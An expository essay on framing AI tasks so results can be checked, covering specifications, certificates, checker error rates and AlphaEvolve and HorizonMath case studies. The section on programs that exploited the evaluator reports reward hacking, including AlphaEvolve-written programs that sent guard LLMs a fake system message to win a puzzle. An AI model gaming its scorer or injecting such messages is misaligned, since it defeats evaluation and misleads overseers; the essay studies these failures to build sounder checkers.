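# How to Frame and Divide AI Tasks So That the Results Can Be Checked

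## What makes an output checkable, and what an engineer can change

Verifying AI output means establishing whether something an AI system produced, such as a proof, a program, a design for a machine part or a long report, is correct. It draws on the older practices of software testing, auditing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish facts about programs. The need for it grew with large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can write prose, code and mathematics on request. Their mistakes tend to look like good work. John D. Cook, a mathematical consultant, observes in *Automation and Validation* that a system which is right nine times in ten could be very valuable if someone has a way to identify its wrong answers.

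How hard it is to find an error depends partly on the request, even when the AI system and the documents are the same. An engineer who asks for the total of four hundred invoices gets a single number, which nobody can check without adding up the invoices again. If the engineer instead asks for a table with the number, page and amount of each invoice, a spreadsheet can do the sum and a clerk can compare thirty rows with the originals. Neither step would reveal an invoice missing from the table, though counting the rows would help.

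### The basic terms, with a sorting program as the example

Suppose someone asks an LLM for a program that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. A *specification* is a precise statement of what counts as a correct output. Here it requires that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. People easily forget the second requirement, but without it, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

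A *verification target* is the exact statement about an output that a check should establish. One example is "Given 3, 1, 2, the program returns 1, 2, 3." A much broader target is "Given any list of up to a thousand numbers, the program returns the same numbers in ascending order." This broader target is also a *behavioural claim*, a statement about what a system does over a stated range of inputs, whatever its internal design.

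A *checker* is a procedure (a program, a proof assistant or a person) that accepts or rejects an output. It is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output and *complete* if it never rejects a right one. If the task is to sort a list, a program that only checks that neighbouring numbers are in order is complete but unsound, because it accepts an empty list even when the original list had numbers in it. A reviewer who rejects every program longer than a page but judges shorter ones without error is sound but incomplete.

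Some checks need more than the answer itself. An *oracle* is a trusted source of right answers or right behaviour. For sorting, the oracle can be the routine that comes with the programming language, and an engineer can run both programs on the same thousand lists and compare the results. A *certificate* is extra material delivered with an answer to make it quick to check. The sorting program could print each number's position in the original list beside it. The checker looks up each position, confirms the number there and ticks the position off. If every position ends with exactly one tick, no number has gone missing.

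An *invariant* is a condition that should hold at every point in a system, or after every operation. For example, one simple way to sort numbers is to repeatedly find the smallest one remaining and put it in the next place. After three rounds, the first three places should hold the three smallest numbers in order. Checking the matching condition after every round also shows in which round the program went wrong. Accountants use an invariant when they require the money entering a transaction to equal the money leaving it. Cook calls such consistency checks necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a payment to the wrong person still balances.

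A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean or Rocq, that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. It could settle the claim about all lists of up to a thousand numbers without sorting any of them. But every check relies on a *trusted base*, which is everything that the check doesn't examine but that must be right for the check to mean what it seems to mean. For a proof in Lean, this includes the computer, the specification, and Lean's kernel, the small core program that inspects the steps. If the specification lacks its second half, Lean will accept a proof that the empty-list program is correct.

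Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong statement than to run into a bug in the proof assistant, since an unknown bug lets a false result through only if the AI's proof is wrong in exactly the way that exploits it. He once looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software for drones. The proof assumed two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and he remarks that nobody would need the software under those conditions.

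The remaining two terms describe how the work is arranged. An *intermediate representation* is a version of the work, produced between the request and the final output, on which checks can run. For example, before writing a paragraph about last year's sales, the LLM can write a short program that computes the figures from the records, and that program can be tested before the paragraph is written. *Conventional decomposition* means dividing a task the way people usually do, by module, step, chapter or lemma (a small result that helps to prove a larger one). People would usually divide a sorting program into one module that reads the file, another that sorts and a third that prints.

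### Why some answers are cheaper to check than to find

Solving a sudoku takes time because the solver must try many candidates against many constraints, but checking a finished grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes once. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) gives sudoku as the clearest case of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. He also gives examples that lack this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a second, but testing it on a general population takes years.

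How easily an output can be checked depends on the verification target. Wei writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. That holds if "works" means that photographs load and comments appear, but a layperson cannot see whether the site stores passwords safely.

Many mathematical answers are easy to check. Cook lists several in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. A student who cannot justify the method that produced a solution to a differential equation can still check the solution by substituting it into the equation. In linear programming, which looks for the best value of a quantity under linear limits, a powerful machine can produce a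 certificate of optimality along with its answer, and a phone can check it. Claims that no solution exists are harder to check, since a long search that finds nothing may have stopped too early, but sometimes a certificate exists for these as well.

A small graph shows both kinds of certificate. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. This one has five nodes, A to E, and the edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and A–D. Colouring A, C and E red and B and D blue proves that the nodes can be split into two groups with no edge inside either group. The checker confirms that each of the five edges has one red end and one blue end, and doesn't need to know how the colouring was found.

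Adding a sixth edge, A–E, breaks the old colouring, because A and E are both red. One of the other 31 ways to colour five nodes with two colours might still work, and for a hundred nodes the number of colourings has 31 digits. But the three edges joining A, D and E form a closed loop that rules out every colouring. If A is red, D must be blue, so E must be red, and E shares an edge with A. If A is blue, the same argument applies with the colours swapped. Any loop with an odd number of edges leads to this clash, so an odd cycle is a certificate that no split exists. Checking it means confirming that the edges are in the graph, that they form a closed loop and that their number is odd.

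By a standard theorem, every graph has either a two-colouring or an odd cycle, so a correct answer to whether a graph can be two-coloured can always include a short proof. Two colours are an unusually easy case, and a computer can also find a two-colouring quickly if one exists. With three colours, a valid colouring is still a short proof of "yes", but nobody knows a comparably short proof of "no" that works for every graph.

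### Preparation, and Wei's law

How easily an output can be checked depends partly on work done beforehand. Anyone with the answer key can mark the final answer to a competition problem in a moment. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases replaces most of the reading, as on the programming-practice site LeetCode. Wei calls this preparation front-loading, and admits that it sometimes helps only a little. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers makes it faster to mark answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but someone still has to look up any answer that isn't on the list.

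From such cases he draws what he calls verifier's law: the more easily people can verify the solutions to a task, the more easily they can train an AI system to solve it. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system makes many attempts and a score for each one shifts its later behaviour towards what scored well. A checker can supply the score. Wei names five properties that make a task suitable:

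- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely
- solutions to one problem can be ranked, so that a better attempt scores higher than a worse one

Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for mathematical constructions by making guesses and scoring them, is his leading example of a system that benefits from all five. The fifth property explains why being easy to check is not enough by itself. For example, a proposed factorisation of a huge number is easy to check, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was.

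Wei also predicted that AI would solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Part of this prediction has quickly come true. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares obsolete the kind of reasoning test that uses easily graded, text-only questions an expert can answer in several hours. AI systems now score too near the top of such tests for the results to be very informative. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, disputes the inference that AI will stay weak wherever checking is hard. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to verify, only more slowly. On one benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. On another, which compares AI scores for philosophical arguments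 with experts' scores, he projects parity in the first half of 2028. Someone had to write the tasks and collect the experts' judgements before any of this could be measured, so these figures support Wei's remark about preparation as much as they weaken the stricter reading of his law.

### What a checker costs, and what slips through

Let p be the chance that one attempt by the AI system is right, g the cost of generating an attempt and c the cost of checking it. With a perfect checker one can repeat until an attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so

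expected cost = (g + c) / p

If generating an answer takes one minute, checking it takes two, and each attempt has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, the expected time to get a correct answer is 3 / 0.3 = 10 minutes. Someone who can do the job alone in eight minutes would be faster, on average, without the system. Doubling p to 0.6 halves the expected time to 5 minutes. Cutting the check from two minutes to twelve seconds reduces it to 4 minutes, and may only require a different output format. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that attempts are independent. A system that misinterprets a problem may do so every time, in which case more attempts won't help.

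Few checkers are perfect. Let f be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker lets through, and suppose for simplicity that it never rejects a right one. Out of all attempts, a share p are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. Hence

wrong share of accepted outputs = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

At p = 0.3 and f = 0.05 this is 0.035 / 0.335, or about 10%. A checker that catches 95% of errors thus leaves one accepted answer in ten wrong. It also finishes sooner than the perfect one, after about 9 minutes instead of 10, because some of the searches stop at a wrong answer. The share depends heavily on how often the generator is right to begin with:

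| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1% wrong | 0.6% wrong | 2% wrong |
| 0.30 | 2% wrong | 10% wrong | 32% wrong |
| 0.03 | 24% wrong | 62% wrong | 87% wrong |

A checker that works well on routine work can therefore pass more wrong answers than right ones on the hardest problems, where p is small and people most want help.

The value of f also depends on the model that generates the answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both generators and checkers on 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions of knowledge and verbal reasoning. The checkers saw the problem and a proposed solution, but never the right answer. As the generators grew stronger, the checkers caught a markedly smaller share of their errors. Checkers recognised right answers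 more often on easy problems, but their success at catching wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. The models are old by now, so the exact rates no longer matter much, but the drop in errors caught with stronger generators is still a warning. Suppose that a new model raises p from 0.3 to 0.6, and that its errors are subtle enough to raise f from 0.05 to 0.2. The wrong share of the accepted answers then rises from 10% to 12%.

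### Whether checking is easier than generating in general

The belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one often comes from computer science. Roughly, the class P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and the class NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. Sceptics point out that this applies only to problems in NP, which are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is trivial to write a program that eventually halts, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

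The usual reply is that people who delegate work don't have to judge arbitrary programs. If a program is too tangled to judge, they can return it and ask for one with no loops or with a proof that its loops end. Similarly, a product of two large primes is hard for others to recognise as such until they are given the primes as a certificate. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but returning whatever is hard to judge keeps the checker sound by making it less complete. The checker can reject correct programs, and some tasks may have no solution that is easy to judge.

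An objection that is harder to answer concerns claims about every input, especially when someone is trying to fool the checker. One successful attack shows that a program has a security hole, but showing that it has none means covering every place where a hole could be, and an attacker needs to hide only one. Sceptics say everyday comparisons are misleading here. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, they argue, because nobody expects the reviewer to find every mistake.

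Optimists reply that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. If one AI system hides a flaw, another can look for it, and a person can confirm a reported flaw by carrying out the attack. Contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code offer some support, since laypeople can often recognise the trick once somebody explains it. Sceptics respond that confirming and repairing many flaws does not show that none remain. They add that flaws too subtle for anyone to recognise would also be missing from the record of known flaws, so their absence from it is weak evidence that they do not exist. Optimists would test this by planting flaws and measuring how long reviewers take to find and understand them.

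The optimists are right about claims that a single example can prove, such as a colouring, a factor or a working attack, while the sceptics are right about claims that something never happens when no proof is supplied. An engineer who can choose between these two kinds of claim has considerable control over how much work checking takes.

### Several ways for a task to be hard to check

Tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons, and a remedy for one difficulty may not help with another. Some tasks have no agreed standard. Mochen Yang, in *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), excludes the beauty of a poem for this reason and sorts the remaining tasks by whether checking them takes little or much effort. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks with unclear goals from those with clear goals where it is hard to tell whether the goal has been met. "Make the website better" has an unclear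 goal, which a conversation with the client may clarify. The goal of "Make the website impossible to break into" is already clear, so talking to the client won't solve the problem of establishing whether it has been met.

Expense and delay are different obstacles to checking. An engineer can pay someone to check four hundred invoices by hand, but has to wait to check a forecast for next year. Waiting does not reliably produce an answer, because experts may still disagree after two years about whether a research programme is sound. Sometimes the person checking lacks the necessary information. An AI system can recommend a refrigerator with a valid argument from the buyer's values, and the buyer may not know those values well enough to spot a false premise.

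Other tasks are hard to check because the most direct test would be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls these tasks "unsafe to verify". For example, giving an AI system control of a power grid is not a safe way to find out whether it would abuse that control. More money would not make the test acceptable, so the checker has to test something else, such as a simulation. The simulation's similarity to the real grid then becomes part of the trusted base. Outputs are also hard to check when they make claims about all inputs or come from someone who wants to deceive, and one task can have several of these problems at once.

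### Three things an engineer can change

A request should establish both what the task should accomplish and how one can verify the result. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) calls the description of the first a *statement specification* and the description of the second a *solution specification*. For a radio, the statement specification is the circuit diagram, and the solution specification is the voltages and currents to expect at various points. For ordinary software, they are a requirements document and a set of tests. Sometimes one text serves as both. For example, "solve x³ − x = 0" describes the task, and one can check a proposed value by putting it into the equation.

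Substitution shows that x = 1 solves the equation, but 0 and −1 solve it too, so an answer of only "1" is correct but incomplete. Showing that a list includes every solution requires a fact beyond substitution, such as that a cubic equation has at most three solutions.

In many embarrassing LLM failures, the task had a statement specification, however loose, but no solution specification. Stoica and colleagues recall a lawyer who submitted a brief with invented court cases, and a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model Chevrolet for one dollar. They suggest looking up every citation in a case database and rejecting any offer below a minimum price. Both checks are easy to run, but they cover only part of the task. A database lookup can confirm that a case exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's argument.

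An engineer can make results easier to check by changing **the form of the output**, as with the sorted list that carries the original positions and the table of invoices. A fixed data format helps a program read the answer, but Stoica and colleagues note that such formats mostly govern an output's syntax and not its meaning, so a correctly formatted date can still be wrong. Stated assumptions also help. An agent asked for the travel time from Venice to Paris may give the flight time between the European cities when the user wanted to drive from Venice, California to Paris, Texas. If the answer names the cities and the means of transport, the user sees the mistake at once.

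The engineer can also change **where the task is divided**. Stoica and colleagues credit modular design with much of the reliability of cars and computers, because a clear specification for each component lets people test, repair and replace it separately. But the step that joins the parts needs its own check, because correct parts can be combined wrongly. If an engineer splits the list 4, 1, 3, 2 in half and sorts each half, the results are 1, 4 and 2, 3. Both are sorted correctly, but joining them end to end gives 1, 4, 2, 3, which is wrong. The number of parts also matters. If a product has a hundred parts, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%.

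The engineer can also change **the claim that is checked**. The claim "This program sorts every list" covers infinitely many inputs, so establishing it requires a proof. But a few lines of code can check the smaller claim "This list is in order and contains the numbers that went in" each time the program runs. That is enough for someone who only needs the list. The check takes a little computing time on every run and doesn't show whether the program will succeed on the next list. If the check fails, the user knows that the list is wrong but still has no sorted list.

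## Mathematical constructions rewritten as programs with a score

Many open problems in mathematics are about how large or small a quantity can be, and a single better example is enough to improve the best known bound. For instance, nobody knows the maximum number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size in eleven-dimensional space without overlapping. An arrangement of 593 balls proves that the maximum is at least 593, and a program can check the arrangement just by measuring distances.

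In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that rewrites programs to raise a score, on 67 problems of this kind from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have reached any one of these results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and the team's choices at that stage strongly affected the results.

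### The loop, and what it evolves

AlphaEvolve consists of an LLM that rewrites programs and an evaluator that scores them. The evaluator is an ordinary program, usually supplied by the user, that runs each candidate and returns a number. The LLM's own assessment of a program doesn't affect this score. A run starts with a few simple programs. In each round, the LLM receives some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions, the evaluator scores these, and the best are used in the next round.

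AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used the same loop on smaller programs. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of LLM samples, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. FunSearch's evaluators had to finish within 20 minutes, but AlphaEvolve's can run for hours.

Suppose the aim is a graph with 50 nodes, as many edges as possible, and no loops of three or four edges. The most direct approach is to ask an LLM for a program that prints such a graph. Varying programs works better than varying lists of edges because very regular graphs often have short descriptions, and the best graph for this problem is very regular. But with this approach, each slow, expensive LLM call produces only one graph, while a conventional search can score a huge number in the same time.

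In *search mode*, the LLM writes a program that searches for a graph. The evaluator runs this program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gives it the score of the best graph it finds. Each new program can start from the best graph so far, so later programs often specialise in small refinements. They can be hard to understand, but nobody has to understand them, because only the graph needs to be verified.

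In *generalizer mode*, the LLM must instead write a program that gives a good construction for every size n. The evaluator averages the program's scores over a range of sizes, so the score only covers the sizes tested. One of the problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for one square in each row and column. The answer is 2112. Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose side is a perfect square, as 2025 is, and AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for such grids. On other grids, one of the resulting programs was only sometimes optimal.

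Testing at large sizes doesn't always help. In a problem about sets of numbers with few different sums and products, AlphaEvolve's sets slightly beat the expected size at primes near a billion. The team analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the sets still being fairly small and would not last as the primes grew.

### A score that can be computed exactly

One of the 67 problems concerns a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its *autoconvolution* is

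(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx

If f describes how likely a random number is to take each value, then f ∗ f does the same for the sum of two such numbers. The problem is to find C, the largest constant for which the peak of f ∗ f is at least C times the square of the area under f, whatever f is. Every function therefore gives an upper bound on C. If the peak of f ∗ f divided by the squared area under f is 1.6, C cannot be more than 1.6. The constant matters in additive combinatorics, where it relates to the size of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

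For an arbitrary f, finding the peak means considering infinitely many values of t. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this by allowing only step functions, which are constant on each of n intervals of equal width. As t changes, the overlap between any two steps grows or shrinks at a constant rate, so the graph of f ∗ f consists of straight segments. A straight segment is highest at one of its ends. The evaluator therefore only has to look at the breakpoints where segments meet, and the largest value there is the true peak. For heights a₀, …, aₙ₋₁, the ratio is

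2n · maxₖ (sum of aᵢaⱼ over all i + j = k) / (sum of all aᵢ)²

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the score in this form when it tests newer systems on the problem.

With a single step of height 1, f ∗ f is a triangle with a peak of 1/2 at t = 0. The area under f is also 1/2, so the ratio is (1/2) / (1/4) = 2. Two steps of heights 2 and 1 give a lower ratio. The sums of products are 2·2 = 4, 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, and 1·1 = 1, so the ratio is 4·4 / 3² = 16/9, or about 1.78. This calculation alone proves that C is at most 16/9.

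Before AlphaEvolve, the best known bounds were 1.28 ≤ C ≤ 1.50992. After Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a description of a known method for choosing how to adjust the heights, it wrote search programs that lowered the upper bound to 1.5032. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) later reached 1.50286 with 30,000 steps.

| Function | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|
| One step | 2 |
| Two steps, heights 2 and 1 | 1.7778 |
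| 1/√(2x + 1/2), at one time conjectured to be the best | 1.5708 |
| Best step function before AlphaEvolve | 1.50992 |
| Georgiev and colleagues | 1.5032 |
| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | 1.50286 |

The 30,000 heights are too irregular to teach a person much, but they are easy to check. The formula needs about 900 million multiplications, which a computer can do quickly, and there is no rounding if the heights are whole numbers. Allowing only step functions cannot make a bound false. The only drawback is that getting close to the best value may take many steps.

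An exact calculation can still use the wrong formula. A related problem allows f to take negative values and concerns the largest absolute value of f ∗ f. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that AlphaEvolve's evaluator found the largest value first and took the absolute value afterwards. Heights of 3 and −2, for example, give sums of products of 9, −12 and 4. AlphaEvolve's formula uses the 9 and gives a ratio of 36, but the inequality as stated requires the 12, which gives 48. The reported bound of 1.4557 fails under the correct formula. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate problems, with a bound of 1.4688 where the absolute value comes first and 1.4557 where it comes last. The mismatch was a human error in the specification, and rerunning the same evaluator would never have revealed it.

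### Giving credit for near misses

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to investigate whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are a distance of 2 apart, so they asked AlphaEvolve to minimize the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs. Counting the touching pairs instead, with 21 as the goal, would give the search no sign of progress when two cylinders move from far apart to almost touching. Wei's fifth property, that a better attempt should score higher than a worse one, addresses this problem.

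For seven cylinders, the total fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. An earlier calculation, which proved that seven is possible, had taken about four months of computer time for one of its solutions. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the total below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the maximum but doesn't prove it. Even a total of 10⁻²³ doesn't prove that seven is possible, because the cylinders might only almost touch. A separate argument has to show that an exact solution lies nearby. The 593 balls in eleven dimensions needed a similar step because the evaluator worked with rounded numbers.

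Partial credit can also let an invalid object outscore a valid one. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in a problem about sets of numbers up to N in which ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1 for any members a and b. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The first part is never more than 1, so a single bad pair brings the score to zero or below. Any positive score therefore guarantees a valid set, and the search can still use negative scores to see which invalid sets are closer to valid.

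### Programs that exploited the evaluator

The first problem the team attempted also involved an autocorrelation, but they let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. It always ended up with highly irregular functions whose scores were impossibly high. A numerical estimate can, for example, miss a narrow spike between two sample points. The team said they would use search mode and step functions if they tried the problem again.

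Terence Tao, one of the four researchers on the project, describes a similar case in his blog post about the work (2025). The task was to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted approximately equal distances, which allowed degenerate solutions where several vertices lay almost on top of one another and so were at almost the same distance from any other vertex. The later score divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the vertices together no longer helped.

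In another problem, the evaluator measured every graph correctly but combined the measurements in a way that gave a false result. The problem was to find how few triangles a large graph can have if a given share ρ of its possible edges are present. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each of which gives a point on a chart of edge density against triangle density. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area under them. The area soon became smaller than the area under the curve that mathematicians had already proved optimal.

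Straight lines between points can fall below the true minimum. A graph with half of all possible edges (ρ = 1/2) can have no triangles, and one with two thirds of them (ρ = 2/3) can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. The line between these points gives 0.111 at ρ = 7/12, but the proven minimum there is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much as possible of the true curve's upward bulges. In all graphs, the minimum never falls as ρ grows and never rises by more than three times the increase in ρ, so the corrected evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. For the two example points, this gives 0.222 at ρ = 7/12, which is a much cruder bound but a valid one. With 100 points under the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

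### Checking every point instead of a sample

Georgiev and colleagues also mention evaluators that tested a condition, such as a function being positive, only at separate points instead of over a whole interval. Suppose a polynomial must be positive everywhere from 0 to 1, and the evaluator tests it every 0.1, including both ends. The polynomial x² − 0.9x + 0.2016 passes all eleven tests, but at x = 0.45 it equals −0.0009. A finer grid would catch this polynomial, but if polynomials that dip slightly below zero score better, the search is likely to find another that dips between the new points.

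An interval check calculates with ranges of numbers. For every x from 0.4 to 0.5, x² lies between 0.16 and 0.25, and 0.9x lies between 0.36 and 0.45. So x² − 0.9x + 0.2016 lies between −0.0884 and 0.0916, and the checker cannot accept it because that range includes negative numbers. If the last term is 0.3 instead, the range is 0.01 to 0.19, so the polynomial is positive at every point from 0.4 to 0.5, including points nobody tested. The same calculation works for the other nine intervals of width 0.1, which proves that the polynomial is positive everywhere from 0 to 1.

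When a range contains both positive and negative numbers, the checker can split the interval and try again. The check is sound as long as the computer rounds every range outwards, but it isn't complete. If a polynomial touches zero but never goes below it, the checker may split intervals forever without confirming that the polynomial is never negative. Exact algebra with fractions can settle some of these cases.

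Both methods take longer than rounded arithmetic. For one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the team wrote a fast evaluator that could let errors through and a slower one that used exact fractions. A search can use the fast one to rank candidates and the exact one to decide what to accept. Requiring proof can also change the final number. When AlphaEvolve looked for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two bends in different planes, the team estimated the volume of its best shape as 1.84 but claimed only 1.81 as proven. The lower figure counts only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor all the way.

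Neither remedy works when part of the evaluator is itself an LLM. In a side experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that tried to find the door with a $110 prize by questioning three guards, played by cheap LLMs. One guard told the truth, one lied, and one was truthful only about a certain door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always win if the guards followed their rules, but the questions confused the guards, and winnings averaged only $83. Later programs sent the guards a fake system message ordering them to tell the truth, and won $110 every time. This raised the score, which measured winnings, but no longer solved the puzzle.

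### Kakeya sets in three and four dimensions

Generalizer mode gave its clearest successes on *Kakeya sets*. Take a prime p and count in a circle, so that 0 follows p − 1. Three-dimensional space then has p³ points, and a Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a whole line in every direction. The question is how few points it can have. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

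p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. The two leading terms were already known, and the new construction improved on what comes after them.

AlphaEvolve had produced only a program that builds the sets. Georgiev and colleagues gave this program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. For each prime p, the formula gives an exact number of points, such as 53 of the 125 for p = 5 and 697 of the 2,197 for p = 13. The team could check it by building the sets for several primes and counting the points. Agreement on a few primes doesn't prove the formula for all of them, but a mistake in the algebra would probably have shown up. Another Google system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, which checked every step. People still had to confirm that the formal statement described the right sets. The translation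 was possible because the proof, though long, was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction has about

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16

points, with an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof showed why the error is not a simple polynomial: the count involves elliptic curves, whose number of points varies irregularly from prime to prime. So there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. Because the proof didn't say how large the constant was, no finite list of sizes could contradict the claim either, since a large enough constant fits any list. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, and the team had to check it by hand. They did the same in five dimensions.

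A claim with an explicit constant, such as "the error is never more than 10 times p^(3/2)", would have been easier to test because a single prime could refute it. It would still have needed a proof, and the constant might have been harder to derive than the original result. But when an AI system supplies the proof, asking for explicit constants is an easy way to get a claim that computed examples could refute.

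### What a good score leaves open

A better step function lowers the upper bound on the autocorrelation constant, but raising the lower bound of 1.28 requires an argument about every possible f. The arrangement of 593 balls in eleven dimensions does not show whether 594 would fit, and the best proven upper limit is 868. In the Olympiad problem, AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for the perfect squares, but it cannot do the harder part, which is to prove that no tiling uses fewer tiles.

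AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several well-known conjectures, but a failed search is weak evidence that they are true, because the search can fall far short of the best answer. One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never goes above 2 or below −2. The longest such sequence is known to have 1,160 terms. Without advice, AlphaEvolve's progress slowed at 200 terms. When the team suggested sequences in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at m and n, or nearly so, AlphaEvolve reached 380 in the same time.

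People can sometimes learn where to look from a failed search. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which coefficients made an inequality true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all other coefficients, but it failed to rule out some of them. The polynomials it did find led the team to notice that they had overlooked the effect of the problem's condition that the roots add up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

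AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on how the request was worded. In one experiment, it failed to find sets of a certain smaller size until it was told that such sets exist. In another, it substantially improved a record, but only after the team gave it code for a classical construction. Georgiev and colleagues report that it always did much better for users who were experts in the problem. The evaluator checks every construction the same way, so neither hints nor expertise affect whether a construction is valid. But a disappointing score may reflect the request rather than the problem itself.

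### HorizonMath and other kinds of certificate

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to a public benchmark called HorizonMath. Each of its 113 problems, most of them unsolved, comes with a program that checks proposed answers. In some problems, the goal is to find a construction that beats a published record. In others, the goal is to find an object that may not exist, and the checker tests whether a proposed object has all the required properties. In the largest group, the goal is to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far compute only as a decimal.

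GPT-5.4 Pro solved three of the open problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved three more, and experts confirmed all six results. One of GPT-5.4 Pro's results beat an AlphaEvolve record for sliding 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. It reduced the area from 0.1148 to 0.1091. The checker uses the same idea as the one for the step functions. A vertical line cuts each triangle in an interval whose endpoints change linearly as the line moves across, so the total length covered is piecewise linear and the checker can add up the area without sampling.

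The check on formulas is weaker because it compares a proposed formula with the known decimal to at most 20 digits, and even a perfect match doesn't prove that the two are equal. A model can also match the digits without discovering anything, for example by writing the decimal as a fraction or repeating the original integral in another form. Wang and colleagues therefore show the models at most five significant digits and use a second LLM to reject forbidden methods. The second LLM rejected 50 numerically correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but valid answers. One of the six results comes with a derivation of the formula, which the benchmark doesn't require.

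Another of the six shows that a construction can sometimes prove a bound that examples usually cannot. The *Ramsey number* R(k, k) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either k people who all know each other or k people who are all strangers. An upper bound is a claim about every possible party of that size, so no single example can prove it. But a theorem from 2024 says that if three functions satisfy certain inequalities throughout an interval, then R(k, k) grows no faster than roughly cᵏ, where c depends on one of the functions. GPT-5.4 Pro supplied suitable functions as a few coefficients and tables of values, and the checker confirmed the inequalities on every part of the interval. This lowered c from 3.7992 to 3.6961. The functions serve as a certificate for the upper bound, but the proof also relies on the theorem, which becomes part of the trusted base.

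## A C compiler tested by mixing its output with a trusted compiler's

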